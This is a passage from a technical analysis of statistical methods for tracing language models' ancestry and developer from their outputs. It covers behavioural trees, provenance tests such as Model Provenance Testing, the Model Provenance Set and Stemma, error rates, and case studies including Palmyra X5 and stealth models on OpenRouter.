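The p-value overstates the evidence because some of the 14 scales overlap. Five concern sycophancy, and two are versions of the same false-balance scale. If each of these groups is counted as one scale, W is still 0.50 over nine rankings, with a p-value of about 0.001.

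Bosnjakovic concluded that developers don't differ reliably in ideological lean, but the data can't support that conclusion. The study found no consistent order of developers on attitudes (W = 0.289, p = 0.48), but only three attitude scales covered all five developers. With so few rankings, even a W of 0.527 would have had a p-value of about 0.18.

Developers can also rank consistently without their models grouping by developer. Bosnjakovic publishes individual scores for three Claude and three Llama models on four of the scales. Across these scales, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is closer to Llama 3.3 70B than to either of the other Claude models, and average linkage would pair the two. Meta's high average comes largely from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Without it, Meta would move from last to third place on two of the scales. Bosnjakovic acknowledges that models from the same developer differ about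 as much as developers do.

Other studies of values also find mixed results:

- *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave models scenarios in which two values conflict. Models from one developer generally favored the same values, but this was less clear for business effectiveness, personal growth and social equity.
- *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) gave 16 models almost no instructions and compared the topics they produced. Similarity was high within every family except DeepSeek.
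- *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) built trees from the probabilities that models assigned to moral statements about different countries. Many groups crossed developers. One contained Bloom, OPT and Llama 3 8B, and another contained Llama 2 70B, Falcon3 7B and GPT-NeoX 20B.

The last study covers mostly older models and includes both base and chat models. Its result would make sense if developers shape values mainly in later training, but the difference could also come from using probabilities instead of written answers.

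### Developer, base model, size, date or style

The models in all these studies differ in several ways at once, and a study may happen to include mostly large or mostly recent models from one developer. Bosnjakovic, for example, tested mainly the smaller, faster Gemini models, so part of the ranking may reflect model size. Both major studies of served models combine these factors under one label.

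Kim and colleagues come closest to separating the effects of developer, architecture and accuracy. They used regression to estimate how much each factor adds to the rate at which two models make the same error, holding the others constant. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer adds 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture adds 7.6. When both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rises by about 5.0 points. On HELM, sharing a developer adds only 2.2 points, while the same difference in accuracy adds 13.5. Ability can therefore matter much more than the developer, at least for commercial models and factual questions.

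The regression doesn't include whether two models share a base model. Unrelated models can have the same architecture, or network design. The 60,726 pairs in the Hugging Face data come from only 349 models, so the standard errors are probably too small unless the calculation accounted for each model appearing in many pairs.

The effect of model size depends on the behavior measured. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b had a similarity of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), models of different sizes within a family often disagreed about the most likely outcomes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between sizes was 0.14 to 0.28 for Qwen and Mistral models and 0.36 to 0.50 for Llama models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that,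 for every developer it tested, larger models' answers to 116 moral scenarios were further from Americans' answers than smaller models' were. A tree built from such answers could group large models from different developers together.

Size can't fully explain Bruckner's results, because relatives were closer even when the pilot study paired large models with small ones. Release date isn't a full explanation either, since the closest pair in Qiao and colleagues' map is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, which they date to 2022 and 2025.

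Style is harder to rule out for long answers. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, note that a classifier by Sun and colleagues identified the source of a text with 97% accuracy, but mainly from characteristic phrases and formatting. To separate such habits from judgments about particular cases, they had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or how emotionally arousing a word is. They then divided each rating into four parts:

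rating = what all models agree on + the model's general tendency + its reaction to this word + random variation.

The third part accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. Models therefore differ in more than whether they tend to rate high or low. Kriegmair and Wulff included two Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models, so their data could also show whether related models react to the same words in the same way, which would be a better test of lineage than the difference between any two models.

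A study could separate the explanations by choosing pairs in which only one of them predicts the greater similarity:

| Explanation | These should be closer | Than these |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | Fine-tunes of one base by two developers | Fine-tunes of two bases by one developer |
| Developer's data and methods | One developer's models, each trained from scratch | Different developers' models of the same size and date |
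| Size or ability | Equally capable models from different developers | A strong and a weak model from one developer |
| Release date | Different developers' models from the same month | One developer's models from different years |
| Answer style | Unrelated models told to use one format | One model told to use two formats |

Several explanations may hold at once, so a regression over all pairs of models, tested by shuffling model names, would summarize the data better than any single comparison. One could compute the distances from Bruckner's published answers, and release dates and benchmark scores are available for many of the models.

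The first comparison works only where developers have disclosed the base models. For closed models, even a study that controls for size, date and style could not separate the effects of shared weights from those of shared training methods, so "developer" is the most specific explanation the answers can support.

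## Tests that attach an error rate to a claimed parent

A score for a whole tree doesn't give the probability that one particular placement is wrong. In the six-model example, five models have a relative as their closest neighbor, but nothing in the tree marks B2 as the exception. An average can also hide large differences between families, such as the one between GLM and Gemini in Bruckner's census.

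Average linkage and neighbor joining also attach every model to the tree, even if none of its relatives are in the collection. Someone who suspects a company of relabeling another developer's model needs a method that can return no parent and has a known rate of false matches.

### Comparing a claimed parent with unrelated models

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares models by the first token they produce after an unfinished sentence, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". The agreement μ between two models is the share of prompts on which both produce the same token.

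No fixed level of agreement proves descent. In one benchmark of pretrained models, pairs of models agreed on 33% of prompts on average, but GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium agreed on 64%. The test therefore needs control models, which resemble the claimed parent in purpose and ability but are not ancestors of the suspect. If the claimed parent is Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the controls might be Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-1.5B.

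The claimed parent must agree with the suspect significantly more often than every control does. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, and the suspect agrees with the claimed parent on 50% of them and with the closest control on 46%. A z-test for the difference between two proportions gives

z = 0.04 / √(2 · 0.48 · 0.52 / 1000) = 1.79,

which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.037. Nikolić and colleagues adjust for the number of controls with the Holm–Bonferroni method. With m controls, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, up to the largest, which only has to be below 0.05. If the other controls are far behind, the result depends on the closest one, and 0.037 is low enough to accept the claimed parent. If that control had agreed on 47% of the prompts, the p-value would be 0.09 and the test would find no parent.

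The 5% error rate covers only random variation in which prompts the tester drew. It isn't the probability that an accepted parent is wrong. Two medical models from different developers may agree more with each other than with any control because they trained on similar text, and with enough prompts that difference will become statistically significant too. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure errors of this kind but can't put a theoretical limit on them.

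### Precision and recall on documented pairs

The errors were measured on two benchmarks. Bench-A has 10 pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 10 declared fine-tunes of each. Bench-B has 531 smaller models, 383 of which have an identified parent among 57 pretrained models. Some of these parents were identified from model names or similar weights instead of declarations.

The test had to identify the parent without being given a candidate. It picked the pretrained model that agreed most with the suspect model and compared it with all the others, which served as controls.

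| Prompts | Bench-A precision | Bench-A recall | Bench-B precision | Bench-B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

More prompts raise recall but lower precision. With few prompts, only strong similarities are significant, and most of these come from descent. With more prompts, the test also detects weaker similarities between unrelated models. At 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% on Bench-A and 82% on Bench-B. Recall had little room to rise, because the true parent was the closest model in only 93% and 89% of cases, respectively.

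Every suspect's parent in Bench-A is among the 10 candidates, so Bench-A doesn't test what happens when the parent is missing. Bench-B includes 148 models with no known parent. At 2,000 prompts, precision and recall on Bench-B imply about 295 correct matches and 26 wrong ones. If all 26 involved models with no known parent, the false-match rate for those models would be about 17%, well above 5%. The true rate could be much lower, since some errors may assign the wrong parent to models that have a known one.

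When the tester names a suspected parent in advance, precision is close to 100%. But the wrong parents in that experiment were chosen at random, and a random pretrained model is seldom the one most similar to the model being tested. In a real dispute, people usually suspect a parent because the two models already look alike, so false matches would be more common.

The choice of controls matters more than the significance level. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% on Bench-A and below 10% on Bench-B, which includes specialized models for medicine and coding. A poor control can also hide a real parent. Bench-B lists both Qwen1.5-0.5B and Sailor-0.5B as pretrained models, but Sailor's developers built it by training Qwen1.5 further, and the two agree on 61% of prompts. Using Sailor as a control therefore makes it harder to confirm Qwen1.5 as the parent of another model.

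### Testing fifty candidates at once

Suppose an investigator compares a suspect with 50 candidate parents, none of which is an ancestor. Each comparison has a 5% chance of a false match. The expected number of false matches is 50 · 0.05 = 2.5, and if the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

Testing a suspect model against 50 candidates at a p-value threshold of 0.05 produces 2.5 false matches on average if none of the candidates is its parent. If the errors were independent, the probability of at least one false match would be 92%. In practice they rarely are, because a suspect that resembles one Qwen model probably resembles several. False matches therefore tend to come in groups, which lowers the probability of getting at least one but doesn't change the average. Requiring a p-value below 0.05/50 = 0.001 for each candidate reduces that probability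 to 5% or less.

Qiu and colleagues observed this problem when they applied existing pairwise methods to each candidate in turn. With 50 candidates, REEF, which compares models' internal activations, had a recall of only about 0.1. They define recall here as the share of derived models detected, but they explain the low figure by saying that the method flagged too many underived models. That explanation fits only if the figure is the share of underived models correctly cleared. If so, a false-match rate of 4.5% per candidate would be enough to produce it, since 0.955⁵⁰ = 0.10.

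A stricter threshold corrects only for chance. If an unrelated candidate really is more similar to the suspect than the controls are, enough prompts will produce even a p-value below 0.001. It therefore helps to compare the candidates with one another, as Nikolić and colleagues do when they test only the closest one. But choosing the closest candidate before testing it can also raise the error rate. If two candidates are exactly tied and the rest are far behind, either could come out ahead by chance, so a 5% test could accept one of them up to about 10% of the time.

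### A set that should contain every ancestor

Testing only the closest candidate has another weakness. If both the parent and the grandparent are among the candidates, the parent has to beat the grandparent by a significant margin, or the test finds no parent at all. The Model Provenance Set, the method that Qiu and colleagues propose, can return several ancestors. It works as follows:

1. For each prompt, measure the distance between the suspect's answer and each candidate's answer, using either the next token or an embedding.
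2. Find the candidate whose average distance is furthest below the average of all candidates, relative to how much it varies across prompts.
3. Shuffle the distances among the candidates, separately for each prompt, and record how far the closest candidate now stands out. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. If a candidate stands out as much as the real one in at most 5% of the shuffles, move the real one into the set and start again with the rest. Otherwise, stop.

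The coverage guarantee is that, as the number of prompts grows, the set contains every true ancestor with probability at least 95%. This guarantee doesn't limit the number of unrelated models in the set. A method that always returned every candidate would have perfect coverage, so the size of the set matters too.

The benchmark of 455 models contains 383 chains with one ancestor, 118 with two and 13 with three. Some of the shorter chains are parts of longer ones. The coverage tests stop at two ancestors because 13 chains with three were too few. Each test used 100,000 prompts and a pool of 5 to 100 candidates, made up of the suspect's ancestors and random unrelated models. With two ancestors among 50 candidates, the resulting set contained both ancestors in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 members.

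For suspects with one ancestor or none, larger pools lowered coverage and produced larger sets. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to models from the ancestor's family, which are more likely to appear in a large pool. "Unrelated" presumably excludes the suspect's siblings. If so, the tests leave out some of the most confusing candidates, even though siblings are common in real collections.

The embedding version of the method had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.96 on pairs from Bench-A, compared with 0.97 and 0.89 for Model Provenance Testing, an earlier test.

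### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes that the prompts are independent and that equally distant candidates don't give identical answers. It is also asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the number of prompts grows without limit. These conditions are easy to accept with 100,000 varied prompts.

A bigger problem is that the proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect. If B2's only candidates are A, at distance 6, and B, at distance 7, this definition makes A the true ancestor. A set containing only A would then count as full coverage, although B2's weights come from B.

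The definition also excludes most grandparents. A parent and a grandparent both qualify only if they are equally close to the suspect, but Qiu and colleagues found that similarity falls with each generation. The 96% coverage for two ancestors is therefore an experimental result that the theorem doesn't guarantee for other models.

The stopping rule requires the unrelated candidates to be about equally distant from the suspect, but real models vary in distance. With 100,000 prompts, a candidate that agrees with the suspect just one percentage point more often than the average candidate would stand out by more than six times the random error in the shuffles. The method should therefore add a model to the set for nearly any pool, even one without an ancestor. Yet Qiu and colleagues report average p-values above 0.85 for pools without an ancestor. The shuffling procedure they describe doesn't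 explain this result, so someone should check it against their code before relying on the small sets.

### Shared wrong answers

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) compare models by their mistakes on multiple-choice questions. They start with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. For each source model, they select 40 questions on which it confidently gives the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated background model seldom gives that answer. They then ask the suspect model each question with the options in four different orders. The score is the share of these 160 answers that match the source's mistakes.

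Like Kim and colleagues, they use only wrong answers so that shared knowledge doesn't count as similarity. The AUC was 0.967 with the selected questions, compared with 0.751 with 40 random ones. The method needs the source model's token probabilities to choose the questions, but it needs only text from the suspect model.

The benchmark has seven groups of eight models. Each group contains a pretrained model, an instruction-tuned model, a merge, a quantized copy and several fine-tunes or adapters, and six of the groups also include a distilled model. The pretrained and instruction-tuned models are the sources. Zhang and colleagues compare each source with the other 55 models, which gives 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. Three of the groups start from different Qwen models, so some unrelated pairs share a developer and a similar training method but not their weights.

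They compare their method with four others. LLMmap uses answers to eight diagnostic questions, LLMPrint uses prompts optimized to reveal preferences between words, and ZeroPrint measures how answers change when some words in a prompt change. The fourth is the agreement statistic from Model Provenance Testing.

| Method | AUC, pretrained sources | AUC, instruction-tuned sources | AUC, all | Related pairs found at 1% false positives | AUC without chat templates |
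|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.967 | 87.8% | 0.965 |
| Next-token agreement | 0.461 | 0.722 | 0.556 | 19.4% | 0.988 |
| LLMmap | 0.480 | 0.851 | 0.665 | 10.2% | 0.652 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.535 | 0.775 | 0.617 | 19.4% | 0.807 |
| LLMPrint | 0.428 | 0.615 | 0.516 | 7.1% | 0.625 |

The low scores for next-token agreement come mostly from the prompt format. The pretrained sources received plain prompts, while most suspects received the same prompts inside a chat template, which changes the next token. When every model received plain prompts, agreement had the highest AUC. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Stemma still found 89.8% of related pairs, compared with 81.6% for agreement.

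The comparison also leaves out Model Provenance Testing's controls and hypothesis test. A chat template that lowers a suspect's agreement with its parent should lower its agreement with the controls too, so the full test might have done better than the raw statistic.

Zhang and colleagues don't report AUC by type of derivation, so the method could have failed completely on one type without the overall figures showing it. At the 1% rate, it missed 12 of the 98 related pairs. The benchmark pairs each of its six distilled models with two sources, so those 12 misses could be all of the distilled pairs.

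The Qwen comparisons also need a separate error rate. A 1% rate allows six false matches among the 672 unrelated pairs, but only 96 of those pairs contain models from different Qwen groups. If all six false matches were among those 96, the rate for models from the same developer would be about 6%. The 1% threshold was also set on the pairs used to measure detection, so the false-match rate may differ for new models.

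The method is less sensitive to how a company deploys a model. In a second benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran each instruction-tuned model with 11 alternative settings, including role-play instructions, added reference text and more random sampling. The method found 93.5% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. This is useful for served models because customers can't see the provider's settings.

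### Adding controls to a tree

The tests and the tree give different kinds of results:

| Method | Result | Can it find no parent? | What the error rate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral tree | A position for every model | No | No rate for a single placement |
| Model Provenance Testing | One candidate or none | Yes | Mistaking chance agreement for a real difference |
| Model Provenance Set | A set of candidates, possibly empty | Yes | Missing one of the closest candidates |
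| Stemma | A score for each pair | Yes, if the score is below a threshold | False matches among the benchmark's unrelated pairs |

None of the tests establishes which of two models came first. Stemma's related pairs even include siblings and pairs in which the suspect is the source's parent. Unlike the tests, a tree shows relationships that nobody thought to check. The agreement statistic can also supply the tree's distances, as in the baseline that Ogawa and colleagues used.

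Researchers can also use the controls from these tests to check where a tree places a model. In the six-model example, B2 is at a distance of 6 from the A models and 7 from B and B1. Suppose a researcher adds C, a model of similar size, age and purpose from an unrelated developer, and finds that it is 6.1 from B2. B2 is then hardly closer to the A models than to an unrelated model, so there is little reason to group it with them.

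A researcher could attach a model to a family only if it is significantly closer to that family than to every control and every other family. The researcher can test the difference by resampling the prompts, and can attach directly to the root, as part of a polytomy, any model that fails the test. With 165 models to place, the Holm–Bonferroni method would compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/165, or about 0.0003.

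Controls can't correct every mistake. If B2's developer had trained it on A's answers, C might be 9 from B2. The A models would then be unusually close to B2, and the rule might well accept the wrong family. The controls would correctly show that the resemblance is more than chance, but not whether it came from weights or training data.

To measure how often the rule makes false matches, researchers can remove all of a documented model's relatives from the collection, rebuild the tree and check whether the rule still assigns the model to a family. Any such assignment is false, whether it comes from chance or from a real resemblance between unrelated models. Repeating this for each documented model gives a false-match rate for single placements. Running the rule with the relatives present shows how many correct placements it still makes.

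## What agreement on documented models allows one to say about undocumented ones

Suppose a tree groups most documented models correctly and places an undocumented model beside the Qwen models. Concluding that the model derives from Qwen takes three assumptions:

1. The method places documented models correctly.
2. The undocumented model resembles the documented ones in every way that affects its placement.
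3. Its true relatives are in the collection.

If all three hold, the placement is informative about the model's ancestry. If any of them fails, the model still gets a position in the tree, and that position looks no different from a correct one.

### Whether the assumptions hold

For judging a single placement, a family's precision is more useful than a score for the whole tree. In Bruckner's census, precision was 0.50 for Qwen and 1.00 for GLM, so a placement beside GLM is much better evidence than one beside Qwen. But the GLM figure comes from only ten models, and its 95% interval extends down to 0.69.

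Precision also covers only the relation that the labels record, so high precision on developer labels doesn't support a claim about a base model.

Undocumented models may differ from documented ones because someone has a reason to hide their origin. Bruckner argues that if a provider imitated another model's answers well enough to pass a test, it would come close to running the real model. Hiding an ancestor is easier, because the developer only has to change the answers and doesn't need to match any particular target. Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade their test.

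The closest stand-ins for undocumented models in the census are the 17 from unrelated vendors that Bruckner labels "other". Only one of them has another "other" model as its nearest neighbor, and the remaining 16 are each nearest to a model from a named family. Some of these placements are right, but a model with no connection to any large family would probably have been placed beside one too.

An unknown model's relatives may also be missing from the tree. Bruckner left out base models, specialized models for code, mathematics or medicine, and models that can't answer without hidden reasoning. The unknown model's direct parent could easily be one of these.

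When Qiu and colleagues tested pools of candidate models that didn't include the parent, four earlier methods lost accuracy and named more false parents as the pool grew. The accuracy of the Model Provenance Set stayed above 0.95, though only against randomly chosen candidates.

### What each claim requires

The claims that people make about two similar models need different amounts of evidence:

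| Claim | What it needs besides a small distance | Can a symmetric output distance support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The models behave alike on these prompts | An estimate of random variation | Yes |
| They share a source of some kind | Unrelated models of similar ability, age and purpose as controls | Yes, with good controls |
| They share an ancestor's weights | Evidence that shared data or distillation wouldn't make them this similar | Only as a probability |
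| One descends from the other | Release dates, or a test that treats the two models differently | No |
| Fine-tuning, distillation or common data caused the similarity | Weights, training records or a developer's statement | No |

A shared source could be a base model, a teacher, a dataset or a developer's training methods, and controls don't separate these four.

The distance between two models can at best change the odds that they share weights. Estimating the size of that change would require pairs of models known to share weights and pairs known to share only a teacher or data. If a certain distance were three times as common in the first set as in the second, observing it would triple the odds that two models share weights rather than only a teacher or data. Bruckner's census can't supply this ratio because its family labels don't separate the two kinds of pairs.

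More accurate tests have the same limit. Zhang and colleagues count distilled models and merges as related, so a match doesn't show how the relationship arose. They advise against basing an accusation on their scores alone, and recommend checking the scores against documentation, licensing and development records.

Release dates can rule out one direction of descent, since a model can't descend from weights that didn't yet exist. But the later model doesn't necessarily descend from the earlier one, because both could descend from a third model. Dates can also mislead if a developer finished a model long before releasing it.

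### How often a placement beside Qwen is right

Qwen's precision of 0.50 applies to the unknown models only if Qwen models are as common among them as they were in the census. In that case, an unknown model placed beside Qwen has an even chance of being a Qwen model.

The census had 30 Qwen models, and 22 of them (73%) landed beside another Qwen model. Another 22 came from the 133 models with other labels, a false-match rate of 16.5%. If a share s of the unknown models derive from Qwen, the chance that a model placed beside Qwen is one of them is

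0.73s / (0.73s + 0.165(1 − s)).

If 10 of 100 undocumented models derive from Qwen, the tree places about 7 of those 10 beside Qwen, but also about 15 of the other 90. So only about a third of the models beside Qwen (7 of 22) derive from it.

This assumes that the other 90 models have relatives in the collection about as often as the census models did. If they have none, more of them will land beside Qwen. The census gives a rough idea of how many. Of the 133 models with other labels, 75 matched a relative and 58 didn't. Of those 58, 22 landed beside Qwen, or 38%. Using 38% as the false-match rate gives the last column of this table:

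| Share of unknown models that derive from Qwen | Chance that a placement beside Qwen is right | Same, if the other models have no relatives in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 4% |
| 5% | 19% | 9% |
| 10% | 33% | 18% |
| 18.4% (as in the census) | 50% | 30% |
| 30% | 66% | 45% |
| 50% | 82% | 66% |

The placement raises the probability in every row, but an investigator still needs an estimate of how common Qwen derivatives are. An investigator who tests a model because customers already suspect Qwen can start from a higher share, but can't then also count that suspicion as confirmation of the result.

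Labeling errors would change these numbers moderately. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and inclusionAI's Ling 2.6 1T, both labeled "other", were grouped with the Qwen models. Bruckner mentions them alongside Cogito, whose ancestry is documented, but cites no documentation for theirs. If 5 of the 22 apparent false matches were Qwen derivatives, the 33% in the table would become 39%.

A more serious problem is that the 73% comes from models labeled Qwen, many of them presumably Alibaba's own. Other companies' fine-tunes may differ more from Qwen. If only 40% of them appeared beside Qwen in the tree, the 33% would fall to 21%.

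If a Qwen derivative's exact parent is missing from the tree, the derivative may still be placed beside another Qwen model. Its position would then indicate the correct family but not the parent, so placement beside Qwen3-Max, for instance, wouldn't show that Qwen3-Max was the ancestor.

The calculation also treats all placements beside Qwen alike, whether the two models are 0.14 or 0.40 apart. Bruckner's published data would allow us to calculate precision separately for each range of distances. The closest matches would probably have a much higher precision than 0.50, which matters for the best-known case in the census.

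### Palmyra X5

Palmyra X5, the flagship model from Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, gave answers that looked like Qwen's. Bruckner measured a distance of 0.141 between it and Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, about the same as the typical distance of 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers.

"Indistinguishable" may be slightly too strong. The halves contain at most 15 answers per prompt, while Bruckner's distance between two models uses all 30. Small samples from the same model differ by chance, and doubling their size roughly halves that difference when there are few possible answers. Two full sets of answers from one model would therefore probably be less than 0.140 apart, perhaps nearer 0.07, so some of the 0.141 between Palmyra and Qwen could be a real difference.

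It would be a small difference, though, since two companies' deployments of a single model are typically 0.227 apart.

Writer has described the model's origin differently. The *Writer Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, contains Writer's answers to a questionnaire, including the statement "Palmyra X5 is not dependent on or derived from any model." Writer made this statement before the census, so it isn't a reply to Bruckner. Stanford gave Writer a point for disclosing this, which doesn't mean that anyone checked it.

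In other answers, Writer also describes a different model. It says the model has 456 billion parameters, about 50 billion of them active, whereas the Qwen model's name indicates 235 billion total and 22 billion active. Writer also reports that 82% of the training text was English and names four other languages, none of them Chinese.

Bruckner's list of benign causes for anomalies includes updated weights, approved quantization and caching. These could explain why an endpoint differs from a reference copy of its own model, but not why it matches another company's. Other innocent explanations fit better:

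- The endpoint may have been running a different model from the one Writer described, through a configuration error or as a temporary substitute. The statement and the measurement could then both be correct.
- Writer may have changed the model after answering the questionnaire, perhaps to one built on Qwen's open weights. Companies often build on open-weight models, and the licenses commonly allow it.
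- Training data may have carried over Qwen's habits. Writer says that an internally developed model wrote its synthetic data, but not whether that model had itself learned from Qwen's answers.

OpenRouter is unlikely to have caused the match by switching between hosts, because its listing for the model, *Writer* (2026), shows only one provider. Shared training data alone also seems unlikely to produce such a small distance, since even Cogito, which inherited DeepSeek's weights, is about twice as far from its closest DeepSeek relative.

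The measurement is therefore strong evidence that the endpoint behaved like this Qwen model and that the two share a source. Shared weights are a plausible explanation, but the answers don't prove that the weights are shared or reveal anyone's intentions.

Two further checks need no cooperation from Writer. Bruckner's published answers would show whether the match is as close in Chinese as in English. A match that close would be surprising for a model trained on very little Chinese. One could also apply Zhang and colleagues' test, because Qwen's weights are public. That test uses academic questions, so agreement on it would be largely independent of agreement on one-word answers about colors and numbers.

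Bruckner didn't notify the companies before publication, arguing that the findings aren't security vulnerabilities, but offers to include their clarifications in later versions.

### Cogito and Nemotron

A somewhat larger distance is weak evidence of ancestry, as two models with documented bases show. Cogito v2.1 has a DeepSeek base, and its three closest neighbors are all DeepSeek models, at distances of 0.268 to 0.308. NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B has a Llama base, but it is 0.303 from Qwen models and further from every Llama model.

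The distances between Nemotron and Qwen overlap with those between Cogito and DeepSeek, but only Cogito's placement is correct. Without NVIDIA's documentation, Nemotron would have looked like a Qwen derivative on about the same evidence. A distance of 0.30 therefore doesn't establish shared weights.

Bruckner notes that Cogito's distances are among the closest 5% of distances between different models. That threshold is less strict than it seems, because on average about eight of the 164 other models fall within it for any given model. Some of those eight are real relatives, since Bruckner counts models from the same family as "different models".

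Bruckner's explanation for Nemotron is that heavy training after the base model stage erased its Llama-like behavior. This would explain its distance from Llama but not its closeness to Qwen. Training on text written by Qwen models could explain both. So could a general similarity among recent models, especially since Qwen offers more possible neighbors than any other family.

Bruckner chose Cogito and Nemotron after seeing the results, so the two cases don't give a success rate of one in two. To estimate the rate, one would list every model in the census that a company built on another developer's base, then count how many appear beside that base in the tree. This would also replace the 40% assumed in the earlier calculation with a measured figure.

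### Closed GPT-3 models

Yax and colleagues made the weaker claim that OpenAI may also have used Common Crawl for its closed models. Three GPT-3 models (ada, babbage and curie) fell near OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW-1B, the group they had linked to Common Crawl.

The suggestion is correct, but it wasn't a prediction. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, had already listed a filtered version of Common Crawl as the largest part of the training data. It would also have been easy to guess without a tree, because web archives were a standard source of training data for large language models. A better test would involve a dataset that only some developers used, and would check whether the tree places the models trained on it closer to each other than to otherwise similar models trained without it.

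Three later OpenAI models, davinci-002, babbage-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, looked closest to CausalLM, a fine-tune related to Qwen. OpenAI released all three in August and September 2023, before CausalLM appeared that October, so they can't descend from the published CausalLM. CausalLM's makers may have trained it on text written by OpenAI's models, or the resemblance may come from similar data or ability. Yax and colleagues claim only that the models look related, and the distances don't support a stronger claim.

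### Attributions that developers later settled

The strongest test of the inference is to place an undisclosed model in the tree before its developer reveals what it is. Companies make this possible when they release "stealth" models, which the public can use under an invented name.

OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025) announced Quasar Alpha in April 2025 as a free prerelease from an unnamed developer. According to 16x Prompt, a software company's site, the researcher Sam Paech built a behavioral tree by analyzing the model's answers with PHYLIP, a set of programs for biologists. The program Paech chose looks for the tree that requires the fewest changes in the models' traits, rather than using distances. It placed Quasar Alpha beside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview.

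OpenAI later confirmed that Quasar Alpha belonged to its GPT-4.1 family, as DewflowAI's *Mystery Solved* reports, so the tree was right about the developer. But the confirmation doesn't show whether GPT-4.5 was an ancestor, so it supports only the claim that the two models share a source. The test also wasn't blind, because other clues already pointed to OpenAI. The service's metadata resembled OpenAI's, and a bug with Chinese text matched a fault in OpenAI's tokenizer.

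In other cases, people relied on different evidence. An anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter in August 2026. SiliconANGLE reported that it matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on six of nine technical checks, including all four that compared token counts. Some testers suspected that it came from Xiaomi instead. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) now identifies it as Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash.

The checks pointed to the right developer and a closely related model, but they relied on token counts, which reflect how a service divides text and aren't part of a behavioral tree. The tester also warned that matching results show shared infrastructure and don't prove identity, since a company can serve two different models on the same system. Z.ai was a likely candidate from the start because it had previously tested GLM-5 under the name Pony Alpha.

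Guesses about who developed an undocumented model can be wrong, as happened with one that appeared in March 2026 under the name Hunter Alpha. Reuters found that Hunter Alpha described itself as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025, the same cutoff that DeepSeek's chatbot reported. This made DeepSeek a plausible candidate. A later article, *The Anonymous 'Hunter Alpha' AI That Broke OpenRouter Benchmarks*, identifies the model as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro.

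A behavioral tree might also have misidentified Hunter Alpha's developer. Bruckner's census placed the later MiMo-V2.5-Pro among the Qwen models. If Hunter Alpha behaved similarly and the collection contained no other Xiaomi model, its closest neighbor would probably have been a Qwen model, which would have suggested another wrong developer.

A correct guess about an earlier model, gpt2-chatbot, also provides no evidence for behavioral trees. *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* (Willison, 2024) reports that people suspected it was a test version of an OpenAI model, and that an error message from OpenAI's platform then confirmed it was OpenAI's.

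These cases include only one success for a behavioral tree, and people are more likely to remember and repeat a correct guess than a wrong one. Researchers could avoid this bias by publishing a placement for every stealth model as soon as it appears, with "no known relative" as a possible result. Even a few placements would be informative. If always naming the likeliest company would be right 30% of the time, that strategy would place five out of five models correctly only about 0.2% of the time, and four or more about 3% of the time.

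Stealth models mainly test whether a method can recognize a developer, because the reveal may not name the base model. They also come from companies that expect to identify themselves, so they are a poor substitute for models whose makers want to conceal an ancestor.

For ancestry, a better test set may already exist. Chen and colleagues manually checked popular models and found 79 with an undeclared parent. Researchers could place these 79 in a tree and compare the accuracy of their placements with that of the 172 models whose declarations were correct. Much lower accuracy for the 79 would show that results on documented models don't carry over to undocumented ones. Similar accuracy would be encouraging, although the reviewers could identify the 79 parents only because other evidence of them existed.
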